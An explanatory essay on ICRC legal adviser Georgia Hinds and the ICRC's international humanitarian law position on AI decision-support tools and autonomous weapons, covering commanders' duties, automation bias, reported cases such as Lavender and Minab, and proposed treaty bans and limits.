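# Georgia Hinds and the ICRC's legal position on AI and autonomous weapons

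## Georgia Hinds, the ICRC and the law of armed conflict

Georgia Hinds is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that helps victims of war and promotes the law protecting them. She works on autonomous weapons, military uses of artificial intelligence and other new technologies of warfare. Her field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not or are no longer fighting.

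Hinds's public work is mostly about two subjects. She has written about software that advises commanders, which she thinks can help them protect civilians as long as they keep checking it and using their own judgment. She also presents the ICRC's case for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

### Career

Hinds holds a degree in law and journalism from Griffith University and a master's in international law from the Australian National University, according to her biography on the ICRC's blog. She practised as a commercial solicitor in Brisbane, Sydney and Singapore. She also advised the Australian government on public international law, including IHL, human rights law and international criminal law, and served as a reservist officer in the Australian Army.

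The ICRC posted Hinds to the Philippines and the Pacific before she moved to Geneva. She held the Pacific post by February 2018, when a caption on the Australian Institute of International Affairs website gave her title as the ICRC's regional legal adviser there. The most recent public record of her role is from July 2026, when the ICRC (2026) listed her as a legal adviser in its account of a panel in Beijing.

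### The ICRC and its neutrality

The ICRC was founded in 1863, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross*. It is not a UN agency or a court, and it cannot make law. States write the treaties, and governments are free to dispute the ICRC's reading of a rule.

Governments still listen to the ICRC, partly because of its mandate to promote and strengthen IHL and partly because of its presence on the ground. The website that hosts its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on autonomous weapons lists offices in over 90 countries, many of them at war. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, drew on this presence when she told a UN Security Council debate on AI that ICRC delegates had spent 160 years seeing what new weapons actually do, rather than what their developers hoped they would do.

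When the UN gathered views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239, the ICRC filed a legal submission. On 24 November 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, spoke at a high-level Security Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change. The title of her statement, Spoljaric's *ICRC president* (2026), says that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Such invitations are evidence of the ICRC's standing, but not that states agree with it.

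Neutrality limits what ICRC representatives can say in public, as Hinds's answer to one question showed in a Swissinfo interview at the end of May 2024, *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’* (2024). The interviewer asked for her view of press reports that the Israeli army had used an AI system in Gaza to target presumed Hamas leaders, with high tolerances for civilian deaths. She replied that the ICRC generally refrains from commenting in public on specific uses of weapons in ongoing conflicts, because it raises them confidentially with the parties. It works this way because its staff need the consent of armies and armed groups to reach prisoners and besieged towns, and a party that expects a public accusation has a reason to refuse.

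She did name the legal questions that such an attack would raise, which is the closest she has come in public to discussing an ongoing case. The questions are whether the commander could reasonably rely on the system's output and whether the commander took all feasible precautions.

### What she has written and said

Her verifiable public record on these subjects is short.

- 24 October 2023, joint blog post. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, questioned the claim that AI advice and faster decisions will spare civilians. Ruben Stewart is the ICRC's adviser on militaries and armed groups.
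- 4 April 2024, signed essay. Hinds (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, examined what the duty to protect civilians demands of commanders who take advice from AI tools. It appeared on Opinio Juris, a blog about international law.
- May 2024, contribution to a report. The report drew on two expert workshops, held in November 2022, about AI in decisions on the use of force. The Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) credits its own researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl with the drafting, and Hinds and her ICRC colleague Neil Davison with contributions.
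- 14 May 2024, panel. Hinds spoke at the launch of the workshop report at ICRC headquarters, as the programme in the Geneva Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024) shows.
- End of May 2024, interview. She told Swissinfo that states should conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.
- 3 July 2026, panel. She spoke on drones and other unmanned systems at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, an appearance known from the ICRC's summary of her remarks.

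Only the April 2024 essay presents Hinds's views alone, and a note at the top states that they do not represent the ICRC or her earlier employers. She wrote the 2023 post with Stewart. In the interview, she speaks as "we" and sets out the ICRC's policy.

Swissinfo's introduction is a little confusing here because it credits her with having "published" two new reports that month. Greipl drafted one of them. According to the Geneva Academy's programme, Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, wrote the other.

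The ICRC's fullest position paper is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which the ICRC (2026) reissued in March 2026. The ICRC presents it as its own work, and Hinds should not be credited as its author, however closely her public remarks follow it. Institutional positions also change. In an older set of questions and answers, the ICRC said it had not joined the calls for a moratorium or ban on autonomous weapons "for now".

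Neutrality probably affects the choice of examples too. Stewart and Hinds discuss only two military errors at any length, Patriot air-defence batteries firing on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Both were American errors that US officials had already examined or explained in public.

### Four rules and a warehouse

The rules Hinds applies to new technology long predate it. Their main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Four of the rules matter here, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy army is storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, with a bakery next door and a block of flats across the street.

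Distinction is the rule that a commander may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The warehouse is a civilian building, but the rockets make it a military objective while they are there. The bakery remains civilian even if off-duty soldiers buy their bread in it. If a guard at the warehouse door drops his rifle and surrenders, he is *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and nobody may shoot him.

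An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. If the warehouse holds sixty rockets ready to fire tomorrow, and the commander expects some broken windows across the street, the attack is clearly proportionate. If it holds three obsolete rockets and eighty people are asleep within the blast, the attack is disproportionate. There is a wide range of cases between these two, and the law has no formula for weighing rockets against lives. The test is what the commander expected on the information available at the time, so a strike may have been lawful even if it went wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody.

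Before deciding to attack, the commander must take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. The commander must check whether the rockets are still there, whether a smaller bomb would be enough, whether the street is empty at some hour, and whether there is time to warn the residents. This duty applies even when the attack is proportionate. Two civilian deaths might not be excessive for sixty rockets, but if a smaller bomb was available and would have killed nobody, the commander had to use it. Hinds stresses that the commander must actively seek information from all sources reasonably available and base the decision on it.

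Constant care, the broadest of the four, is the duty to spare civilians throughout all military operations, not only during attacks. Long before anyone plans a strike on the warehouse, the same commander decides where to billet troops and position artillery. Placing a battery beside the town's school would endanger the pupils even before anyone fired a shot. In her essay, Hinds lists ground operations, defensive preparations, the quartering of troops and searches among the activities the duty covers. She describes it as an obligation of conduct, which means compliance depends on what the commander did to reduce the risk.

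She also contrasts distinction and proportionality, which mainly prohibit certain actions, with constant care and precautions, which require commanders to act. She infers that militaries should ask how they might design a software tool specifically to protect civilians, as well as how it might help them win with less harm.

If the commander has a program that flags the warehouse as a rocket store, the four duties stay the same and none of them passes to the program. They bind the parties to the conflict and the people who fight for them. The ICRC states in its answers on military AI that IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare, and it added in its submission to the UN that the humans using a system, rather than the system, must comply with the law. The US Department of Defense takes the same position in its law of war manual, which Stewart and Hinds quote.

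### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The ICRC distinguishes between autonomous weapon systems and AI decision-support systems, which public debate often conflates. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. An AI decision-support system is a computer tool that displays, combines or analyses data, or recommends actions, for a human who decides. A rough test is whether the last human act before the strike determined what the weapon would hit.

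By the wording of the definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon even though it contains no computer, although states have long dealt with mines in separate treaties. A soldier buries and arms the mine, and weeks later it is set off by the weight of a lorry that the soldier never chose. If the soldier instead hides by the road and fires the charge by wire when the lorry arrives, the definition no longer fits because a person has selected the target, which has nothing to do with AI.

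Many warships carry a fast-firing gun as a last defence against missiles. Because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to react, they can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it tracks and fires at whatever matches a target profile, the generalised pattern that triggers a strike. For this gun, the pattern is mainly speed and course. The gun is an autonomous weapon in that mode but not when an operator has to approve each engagement, so its classification depends on how the crew set it.

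A drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon. In its older questions and answers, the ICRC made this point about the drones then in use, which might have an autopilot but needed human operators to select targets and fire. A drone becomes an autonomous weapon if its software lets it select and strike a vehicle on its own after it loses its radio link.

It is harder to establish how many drones now operate autonomously. In May 2024 Hinds told Swissinfo that, in the ICRC's assessment, armed forces were still remotely piloting or overseeing drones, even those that manufacturers advertised as able to operate autonomously. That assessment is now two and a half years old. According to the ICRC, Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told the Beijing panel in July 2026 that unmanned systems were mainstream in current warfare and increasingly autonomous.

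The last case is decision-support software that ranks targets for an officer. It takes in drone video, intercepted calls and old strike reports, and lists twenty buildings in order of priority. The officer picks one and orders the attack. Hinds says such tools do not make decisions and need not be part of any weapon, but can strongly influence what people decide. If the top of the list is connected directly to a missile launcher, with no officer in between, the whole arrangement becomes an autonomous weapon system, even though the ranking software is unchanged.

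A difficult case is an officer who approves every entry within seconds and checks none of them. The system still counts as decision support, because the definition requires only that a human makes the decision, regardless of how much thought goes into it. Whether the officer acted lawfully depends on the four rules, and above all on whether checking the entries was feasible.

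## AI tools that advise commanders, and who answers for an attack

In her signed essay of April 2024, *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making*, Hinds accepts that advisory software can help commanders.

The commander must first ask whether the tool suits the task. Hinds thinks AI can be useful where there is good data and a clear goal. Modelling a weapon's effects comes close to this, because militaries have tests and simulations of what a given bomb does to a given wall. Inferring a person's intent does not, because an army has few reliable records from which a program could learn whether a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb or mending a water pipe. Enemies also try to mislead anyone watching them.

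Hinds wrote that AI systems generally could not transfer knowledge from one context to another. General-purpose models have since become much better at this, but a better model does not make up for missing data about an enemy. Even modelling a weapon's effects is less reliable than it seems, because predicting deaths requires knowing who is in the building as well as what the blast will do.

A program can search more footage and public records than any staff could, which helps commanders meet their duty to use all reasonably available information. Hinds reports a further argument that IHL might require an army to use such a tool if it already has one and can feasibly use it. No army has to buy one, but a commander who left a working tool switched off and hit a clinic that it would have shown would have to explain why they didn't use it.

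Hinds thinks it unlikely that a commander could reasonably rely on one system's output alone, especially when there is time to cross-check. She wants the checks to use different kinds of intelligence, to guard against errors embedded in the system. For example, two programs that draw on the same phone records can produce the same wrong answer.

Hinds compares these tools with no-strike lists, in which militaries record hospitals and other sites that they must not attack. A commander has good reason not to attack a listed building, but cannot assume that an unlisted one is a lawful target, because most civilian buildings never appear on such lists and the list may be out of date. In the same way, the lack of a warning from a program does not mean that a building may be attacked. The program is also harder to check than a list, since it may draw on more datasets than any user could verify.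 Hinds therefore wants users to know which datasets a tool uses, how current they are and how much weight each carries.

### Ten minutes or two hours

In an invented example, a program flags a three-storey building as an enemy command post, with a score of 85 out of 100. It bases the score on radio signals from the building and on military vehicles parked outside during the past week. An intercepted call suggests that the officers inside will leave in ten minutes.

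The commander can still check the score in ten minutes. A drone already overhead can look for signs of civilian life, such as washing on the balconies. An analyst can say which inputs produced the score and how old they are, while someone else checks the no-strike list and works out whether a smaller bomb would do. If these checks support the score, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive, the attack may be lawful even if the officers turn out to have left the day before. If the checks leave real doubt, the commander must hold fire. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a house is in military use must presume that it is not.

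If the commander has two hours, the same score justifies much less, because there is time to watch who comes and goes, compare the radio signals with another kind of intelligence and wait for the street to empty. A commander who attacks on the score alone has failed to take feasible precautions, even if the building really is a command post.

The commander also needs to check the deadline. If the officers will be back tomorrow and threaten nobody tonight, the commander has a day to decide rather than ten minutes.

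### Why checking is difficult

Stewart and Hinds, in their October 2023 post, explained that an AI tool's output is hard to check because errors compound when one program feeds another. Suppose a program that analyzes drone video mislabels a water tanker as a fuel truck, a second program uses fuel trucks to locate supply depots, and a third ranks the depots for attack. The officer sees only the ranking and may have no practical way to trace the error back to the tanker.

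They also warned that AI systems can behave in ways nobody can explain, citing a fall in the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, from 83.6% to 35.2% on a maths problem in three months. The figures are correct, but the drop is easier to explain than the post suggests. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions 500 questions about "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing the number with the sum of the squares of its digits. Both versions were told to reason step by step. The March version did so, but the June version usually gave only an answer, and the average response shrank from over 2,000 characters to ten. Without that instruction, the paper's figures imply scores of about 27% in March and 32% in June, so the later version was no worse at answering directly but had mostly stopped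 following the instruction to show its steps. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 30.6% to 48.2% over the same period.

Both models are long out of date, and the leading models of 2026 can do far harder mathematics. The episode still supports the narrower point that an update can change how a model responds to the same instruction, so an army cannot assume that its test results for a tool still hold after the tool is updated.

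The other difficulty is that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information. Stewart and Hinds cite the Patriot shootings of 2003, when the system misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. An investigation found that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This makes the example slightly awkward, because the operators were obeying their training at least as much as they were showing bias.

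The workshop report to which Hinds contributed dealt with the same concerns. The Geneva Academy describes it as a preliminary account of the challenges and risks, so it is evidence of specialists' concerns, not of how often officers make mistakes. In August 2024, Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser, and Greipl, who drafted the report, followed it with proposed limits on the design and use of such tools (Zhou and Greipl, 2024).

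*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9% for 702 young, university-educated members of the public who did the same task in 2022. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

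The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Hinds wants commanders to pay attention to reliability in this way. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers interpret as distrust of algorithms. I would put less weight on that figure because they counted anyone who did not switch, which may have included people whose first answer was already right.

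These results are encouraging, but a cadet filling in a survey is under much less pressure than an officer in a war. A wider review of research on AI advice, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), is also somewhat encouraging. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not, but the evidence for it was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. However, Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the tool was consistently accurate, perhaps because they had stopped checking it.

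### Does faster software give commanders more time?

Supporters of these tools argue that they let commanders be more patient. If software does a day's analysis in a minute, the commander can spend the day watching the target. Stewart and Hinds reply that this oversimplifies targeting, because extra time matters at every stage. Staff may not understand the situation if they receive a finished plan instead of working through it themselves. Some information also takes a fixed time to collect. To find out when children walk past a building on their way home, someone has to watch it until they do.

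Stewart and Hinds give the example of the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces did not have time to develop a "pattern of life", a picture of who normally comes and goes. They add that older footage would not have helped, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved.

The example is less clear than they suggest, because American drones had followed the car for about eight hours before the strike. An Air Force review later pointed to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, so more time helps only if people use it to look for signs that they are wrong.

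I think their reply to the supporters is only partly right. Software cannot shorten a day's observation, but if an attack has to happen by six o'clock, a program that finishes the analysis by noon leaves the afternoon for watching. Commanders may not use the afternoon that way, though. Recent wars suggest that they often look for more targets instead. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps that used the Maven targeting system needed only twenty people to match a cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. They also say AI tools played a key part in US strikes on thousands of Iranian targets in a short period in 2026.

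### The case that these tools protect civilians

Militaries without AI also kill people by mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

AI may be most useful for predicting harm that a commander would otherwise struggle to foresee. In *Deciding under algorithms*, a post on the ICRC's blog, independent legal researcher Geairon (2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. Without modelling, an officer knows that bombing it will cut the power, but not for how long. A model of the grid can estimate how long the cut will last and whether it will stop the water pumps and hospitals. The officer then has to include that harm in the proportionality assessment,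 and can less easily claim that it was unforeseeable. Geairon also warns that a model can hide harm. For example, aid often travels by informal routes that no database records, so a simulation will miss the effect of cutting them.

Stewart and Hinds mention tools built specifically for protection, such as software that alerts troops to civilians or recognises protective emblems. These tools seem to me the easiest to defend, as long as nobody treats the lack of an alert as permission to fire.

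There is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm in actual wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of targeting AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The AI may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change in the same years. Still, the finding counts against claims that AI will automatically protect civilians.

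The hardest recent case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, blames AI in its headline, but the Bloomberg account it summarises also lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

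If that account is right, what happened at Minab is close to what Hinds warned about two years earlier, a system running on old data with too little checking. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The new checks could help if they use different data from the original recommendation, but they will probably repeat the mistake if they use the same old images.

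### What a 10% error rate means

Swissinfo's introduction to its May 2024 interview with Hinds cited up to 37,000 potential targets and a 10% margin of error for Lavender, an Israeli army system used in Gaza. Both figures come from an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024). Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the publications that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army authorised sweeping use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about 90% of them.

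The number of potential targets peaked at 37,000, which is not the number of people killed. A 10% error rate would mean that roughly 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, for instance, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. One officer said that the army lowered the score needed for a strike on days when it ran short of targets, which would probably have raised the error rate.

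When an army scores a whole population, even an error rate that would be excellent in most settings can put thousands of civilians on a target list. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that the system wrongly marked only about one resident in 600.

The same officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. That check could not catch a civilian man whom the system had marked by mistake. The army rejected this account and said that an analyst must independently examine every target. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, reported that the army also described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Fortune, which published the article, could not verify the officers' claims. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting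 seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

Automation bias cannot be the whole explanation on either account, because officers who know that one name in ten is wrong have not been misled about the system's accuracy. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews would probably result from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

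One officer defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, and assessing it requires the error rate of human analysts judging the same people. But even if the system makes few errors on average, an army must still check each individual when it has the time and means.

Swissinfo asked Hinds about the case, referring to "error margins of up to 100 civilian deaths per target", and she declined to comment. Swissinfo confused errors, such as marking the wrong person, with the bystander deaths that a commander accepts in advance, which are a matter of proportionality. According to the officers, the army accepted 15 or 20 such deaths for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander.

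### Who answers for an attack

Speaking for the ICRC, Hinds gave Swissinfo two questions that serve as a general test of a commander's conduct in an attack that relied on AI advice. They are whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice and whether the commander took feasible precautions.

When a person orders an attack on bad advice from an AI tool, Hinds's test applies to that person just as it would if the advice had come from a human informant. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone. So as a matter of law, I think advisory tools mostly don't create the accountability gap that some critics of military AI describe, in which civilians may die through a software error and nobody can put the software on trial.

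Convicting an individual is much harder. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or, on some readings, recklessness, and an officer who trusted an approved tool in good faith may have had none of these. Responsibility is also spread across many people. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that people may still formally make the decisions without thinking critically enough about the software's recommendations.

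If the officers' account of Lavender is true, the analyst with 20 seconds was following an approved procedure, so Hinds's questions should also go to whoever approved it. Was it reasonable to use the system on a whole population after checking several hundred names, and to drop the individual checks while knowing the error rate? When procedures instruct staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to senior levels of the military, not the operator. Hinds spoke of a single commander, and her test would be more useful if it explicitly covered the people who set the thresholds and write the procedures.

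Geairon argues that investigators can judge an attack only if they can trace how people interpreted and weighed the available information. Without a record of what the screen showed or which version of the software was running, they may be unable to tell whether the commander was careful.

Sometimes nobody will be at fault. A commander may check everything that can be checked and still kill civilians because the tool was wrong in a way nobody could have known. The same can happen with an inaccurate map, and the law has long excused careful people who make honest mistakes. I worry that AI could make such mistakes much more common by helping armies attack more targets.

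The accountability gap is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons, because no person chose the particular target. Hinds's test then has to apply to the decision to activate the weapon, when a human must assess what it is likely to strike. If the commander could foresee the weapon's effects, responsibility works much as it does for other weapons. If the effects were not foreseeable, activating the weapon may have been unlawful, but it would be hard to prove recklessness against a commander whose army had supplied the weapon and vouched for it. The ICRC's 2025 paper on autonomous weapons excludes accountability from its scope and does not explain how Hinds's test would work in such a case.

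## Which autonomous weapons the ICRC wants banned or restricted, and why

The ICRC builds its case for bans and limits on the moment when someone activates the weapon. Its position paper of October 2025 makes an argument with four steps:

1. People, not weapons, must judge whether an attack is lawful, and the answer depends on the circumstances of that attack.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will strike, when or where.
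3. The user must therefore judge, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whoever or whatever sets it off.
4. Nobody can make that judgement unless tight limits on targets, area, time and setting keep the number of possible outcomes small.

Hinds told Swissinfo in May 2024 that the ICRC had concluded that a treaty should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and "those that directly target people", and strictly constrain the rest.

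Few governments dispute that people must make the legal judgement, but how much users know about what an autonomous weapon will hit varies a good deal. A ship's crew who switch a gun to automatic against incoming missiles have a fair idea of what it will hit, unlike someone who releases a drone to look for trucks across a whole province.

### Must every possible strike be lawful?

The argument relies mainly on the demand that the user vouch for every possible strike, which depends on when an attack begins. Each time the weapon selects and strikes something, the ICRC treats that as an attack that began at activation, because no human acts or can judge after that point. It notes that a 1996 treaty on mines already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The paper acknowledges that others define an attack differently.

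Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that commanders should assess military advantage over an attack "as a whole". The ICRC cites the US law of war manual for the same view. On this view, a commander who sends twelve drones against an air-defence network need not show that striking each radar alone justified the harm around it. The ICRC agrees where the strikes serve a single objective, and gives a similar example. But it insists that the attack must still be a finite event with defined limits, and that unconnected strikes each need their own justification.

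This disagreement matters less than it seems because it concerns only how to count military advantage under the rule of proportionality. The rule of distinction still applies to each target, so eleven lawful strikes on radars would not make a twelfth strike on a civilian bus lawful.

The United States challenged the standard more directly in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. Under the draft articles it promotes, commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to deny the enemy access to a place that is itself a military objective. They may rely on the weapon in good faith and with due diligence. Whether this is lawful may depend on how well they expect the weapon to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is.

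The paper limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable changes and calls for "a reasonable degree of certainty". Without these limits, a literal reading of the ICRC's standard would rule out every weapon, since any weapon can malfunction. The American and ICRC positions differ most over risks that the commander knows about. Suppose tests show that one strike in fifty will hit a civilian lorry. The American test seems to let the commander weigh that figure against the urgency and the other weapons available. For the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off.

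### Unpredictable weapons

One ban the ICRC proposes covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A user who doesn't know what will trigger a weapon cannot judge its possible strikes, which the ICRC compares to firing blind. A weapon may fail this test by design, whatever the setting, or only in particular conditions. For example, a sensor that reliably identifies tanks on open ground by day may do badly at night, in smoke or against decoys, and the user has to know this before activating the weapon.

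The clearest case is a weapon that keeps learning after activation. Even if engineers and lawyers tested it thoroughly, it will have changed by the time it strikes a few days later.

Swarms raise a related difficulty, because drones that respond to one another can behave as a group in ways that nobody programmed. The commander can then rely only on probabilities, and the ICRC finds it hard to accept that these would be enough. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, and the law does not forbid artillery, but they know from test firings how widely shells scatter. A swarm reacts to its surroundings and to the enemy, and tests can cover only a fraction of those conditions.

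The paper is unclear about how much machine learning it would ban. Its main legal analysis focuses on systems that are opaque or that change after activation, but in its final recommendations it says more broadly that weapons incorporating machine learning are likely to be unpredictable. A program that is trained to recognise tanks in a laboratory and then frozen does not change after activation. Testers can measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, even if nobody can explain each answer. If "explain" is a separate requirement, the ban could cover most modern image recognition, including systems that make few mistakes.

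In the interview, Hinds described a narrower category of weapons, those whose effects users cannot control, for instance when machines "learn" on their own. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS), is also narrower. It would prohibit use where the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires, but it does not include a requirement to explain them. That wording is easier to defend because it concerns the weapon's effects on people rather than the kind of software it contains.

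### Weapons that target people

The ICRC also wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to target people directly. Its paper compares a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The movements may look much the same in sensor data, but the law protects only the first soldier from attack.

Armies disagree about the signs of surrender. According to a 2018 article by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, which the ICRC cites, Belgium and France take a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers are also hard to recognise, because they may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get help. With civilians, sensors cannot detect the motive that can determine whether an attack is lawful. A civilian who steals weapons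 from an army base to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing it, but one who steals them for personal gain remains protected.

A correct judgement can also go out of date within seconds. A commander who activates a weapon at noon may know that only enemy fighters hold a trench, but cannot know which of them will be wounded ten minutes later.

The paper adds that the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury might break this rule, since its later strikes could hit people already put out of action by earlier ones.

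Better sensors might solve some of this. The United States warns against hasty judgements about future technology and argues that AI can improve the identification of targets. Hitoshi Nasu, a scholar whom the ICRC cites in support, wrote that using these weapons "without appropriate capabilities to identify and spare victims of war" would violate the ban on denying quarter, which implies that using weapons with those capabilities might not.

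The ICRC replies that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture, and cites a 2015 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so it is risky to base a permanent ban on this claim. The ICRC has a stronger argument that the user has to judge at activation, before knowing who will be there or what they will be doing. But if a weapon reliably spared everyone who was out of the fight, a user could take that into account, and the legal case for a ban would be much weaker.

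The ethical case for a ban would remain. The ICRC (2021) argued that machines have no moral agency, however sophisticated they are, and that a person may choose not to kill even when the law permits it. The 2025 paper excludes ethics from its scope but still gives ethical unacceptability as one reason for the ban.

Soldiers can surrender to a machine if a person is watching through it. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Army Recognition's *Ukraine captures Russian position using only drones in first-ever combat operation* (2026) reports that the defenders surrendered, and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* reports that humans controlled the machines throughout.

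The ban would protect a soldier on foot, but not the same soldier inside an armoured personnel carrier, which is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's reason is that a sensor can identify a vehicle far more reliably than it can determine a person's legal status. But the crew may also be wounded or trying to surrender, and a weapon that identifies its target only by the shape of the hull would strike anyway.

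A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has so far had much less support than regulation in general. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) counted 58 submissions. Of these, 47 supported some prohibitions or regulations, but only 12 mentioned the need for this ban. The *Rolling text* prohibits attacks on civilians but contains no general ban on targeting people.

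### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

The ICRC would permit the remaining weapons only under a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only military objectives by nature.
- **Scale:** a limited area, duration and number of strikes.
- **Setting:** only places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** a person who can monitor the weapon, intervene and switch it off, as far as feasible. Otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

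The ICRC wants to limit targets because some objects are more likely than others to change legal status. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets the kind of utility truck enemy soldiers are using may strike a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle for a day to carry troops to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only during that use. A weapon launched against it in the morning could hit it after it has been returned to its owner.

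Attacking even a tank may be unlawful if the street around it is full of people, so the ICRC also wants the other limits. In a hypothetical example, an army has drones that strike anything with the shape and heat of a tank. Under one plan, a drone searches four square kilometres of farmland for 30 minutes. Scouts have just confirmed that the villagers have left, and an operator watches the video and can call off a strike. Under the other, drones of the same type search 1,600 square kilometres, including two towns, for three days with nobody watching.

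Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of the exposure, which is 2 square-kilometre-hours for the small plan and 115,200 for the large one. Suppose something the drones would mistake for a tank, such as a tracked excavator, turns up once in every 10,000 square-kilometre-hours. Under the small plan, the drones would encounter one about once in 5,000 missions, while under the large plan they would encounter 11 or 12 per mission. This estimate leaves out refugees walking beside real tanks and crews climbing out to surrender. Both plans use identical drones, so approving or banning the drone itself would not address this difference.

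The ICRC does not specify a maximum area or number of hours. A single figure could hardly suit both the open sea and the edge of a city, but without a figure, an army can describe almost any mission as limited.

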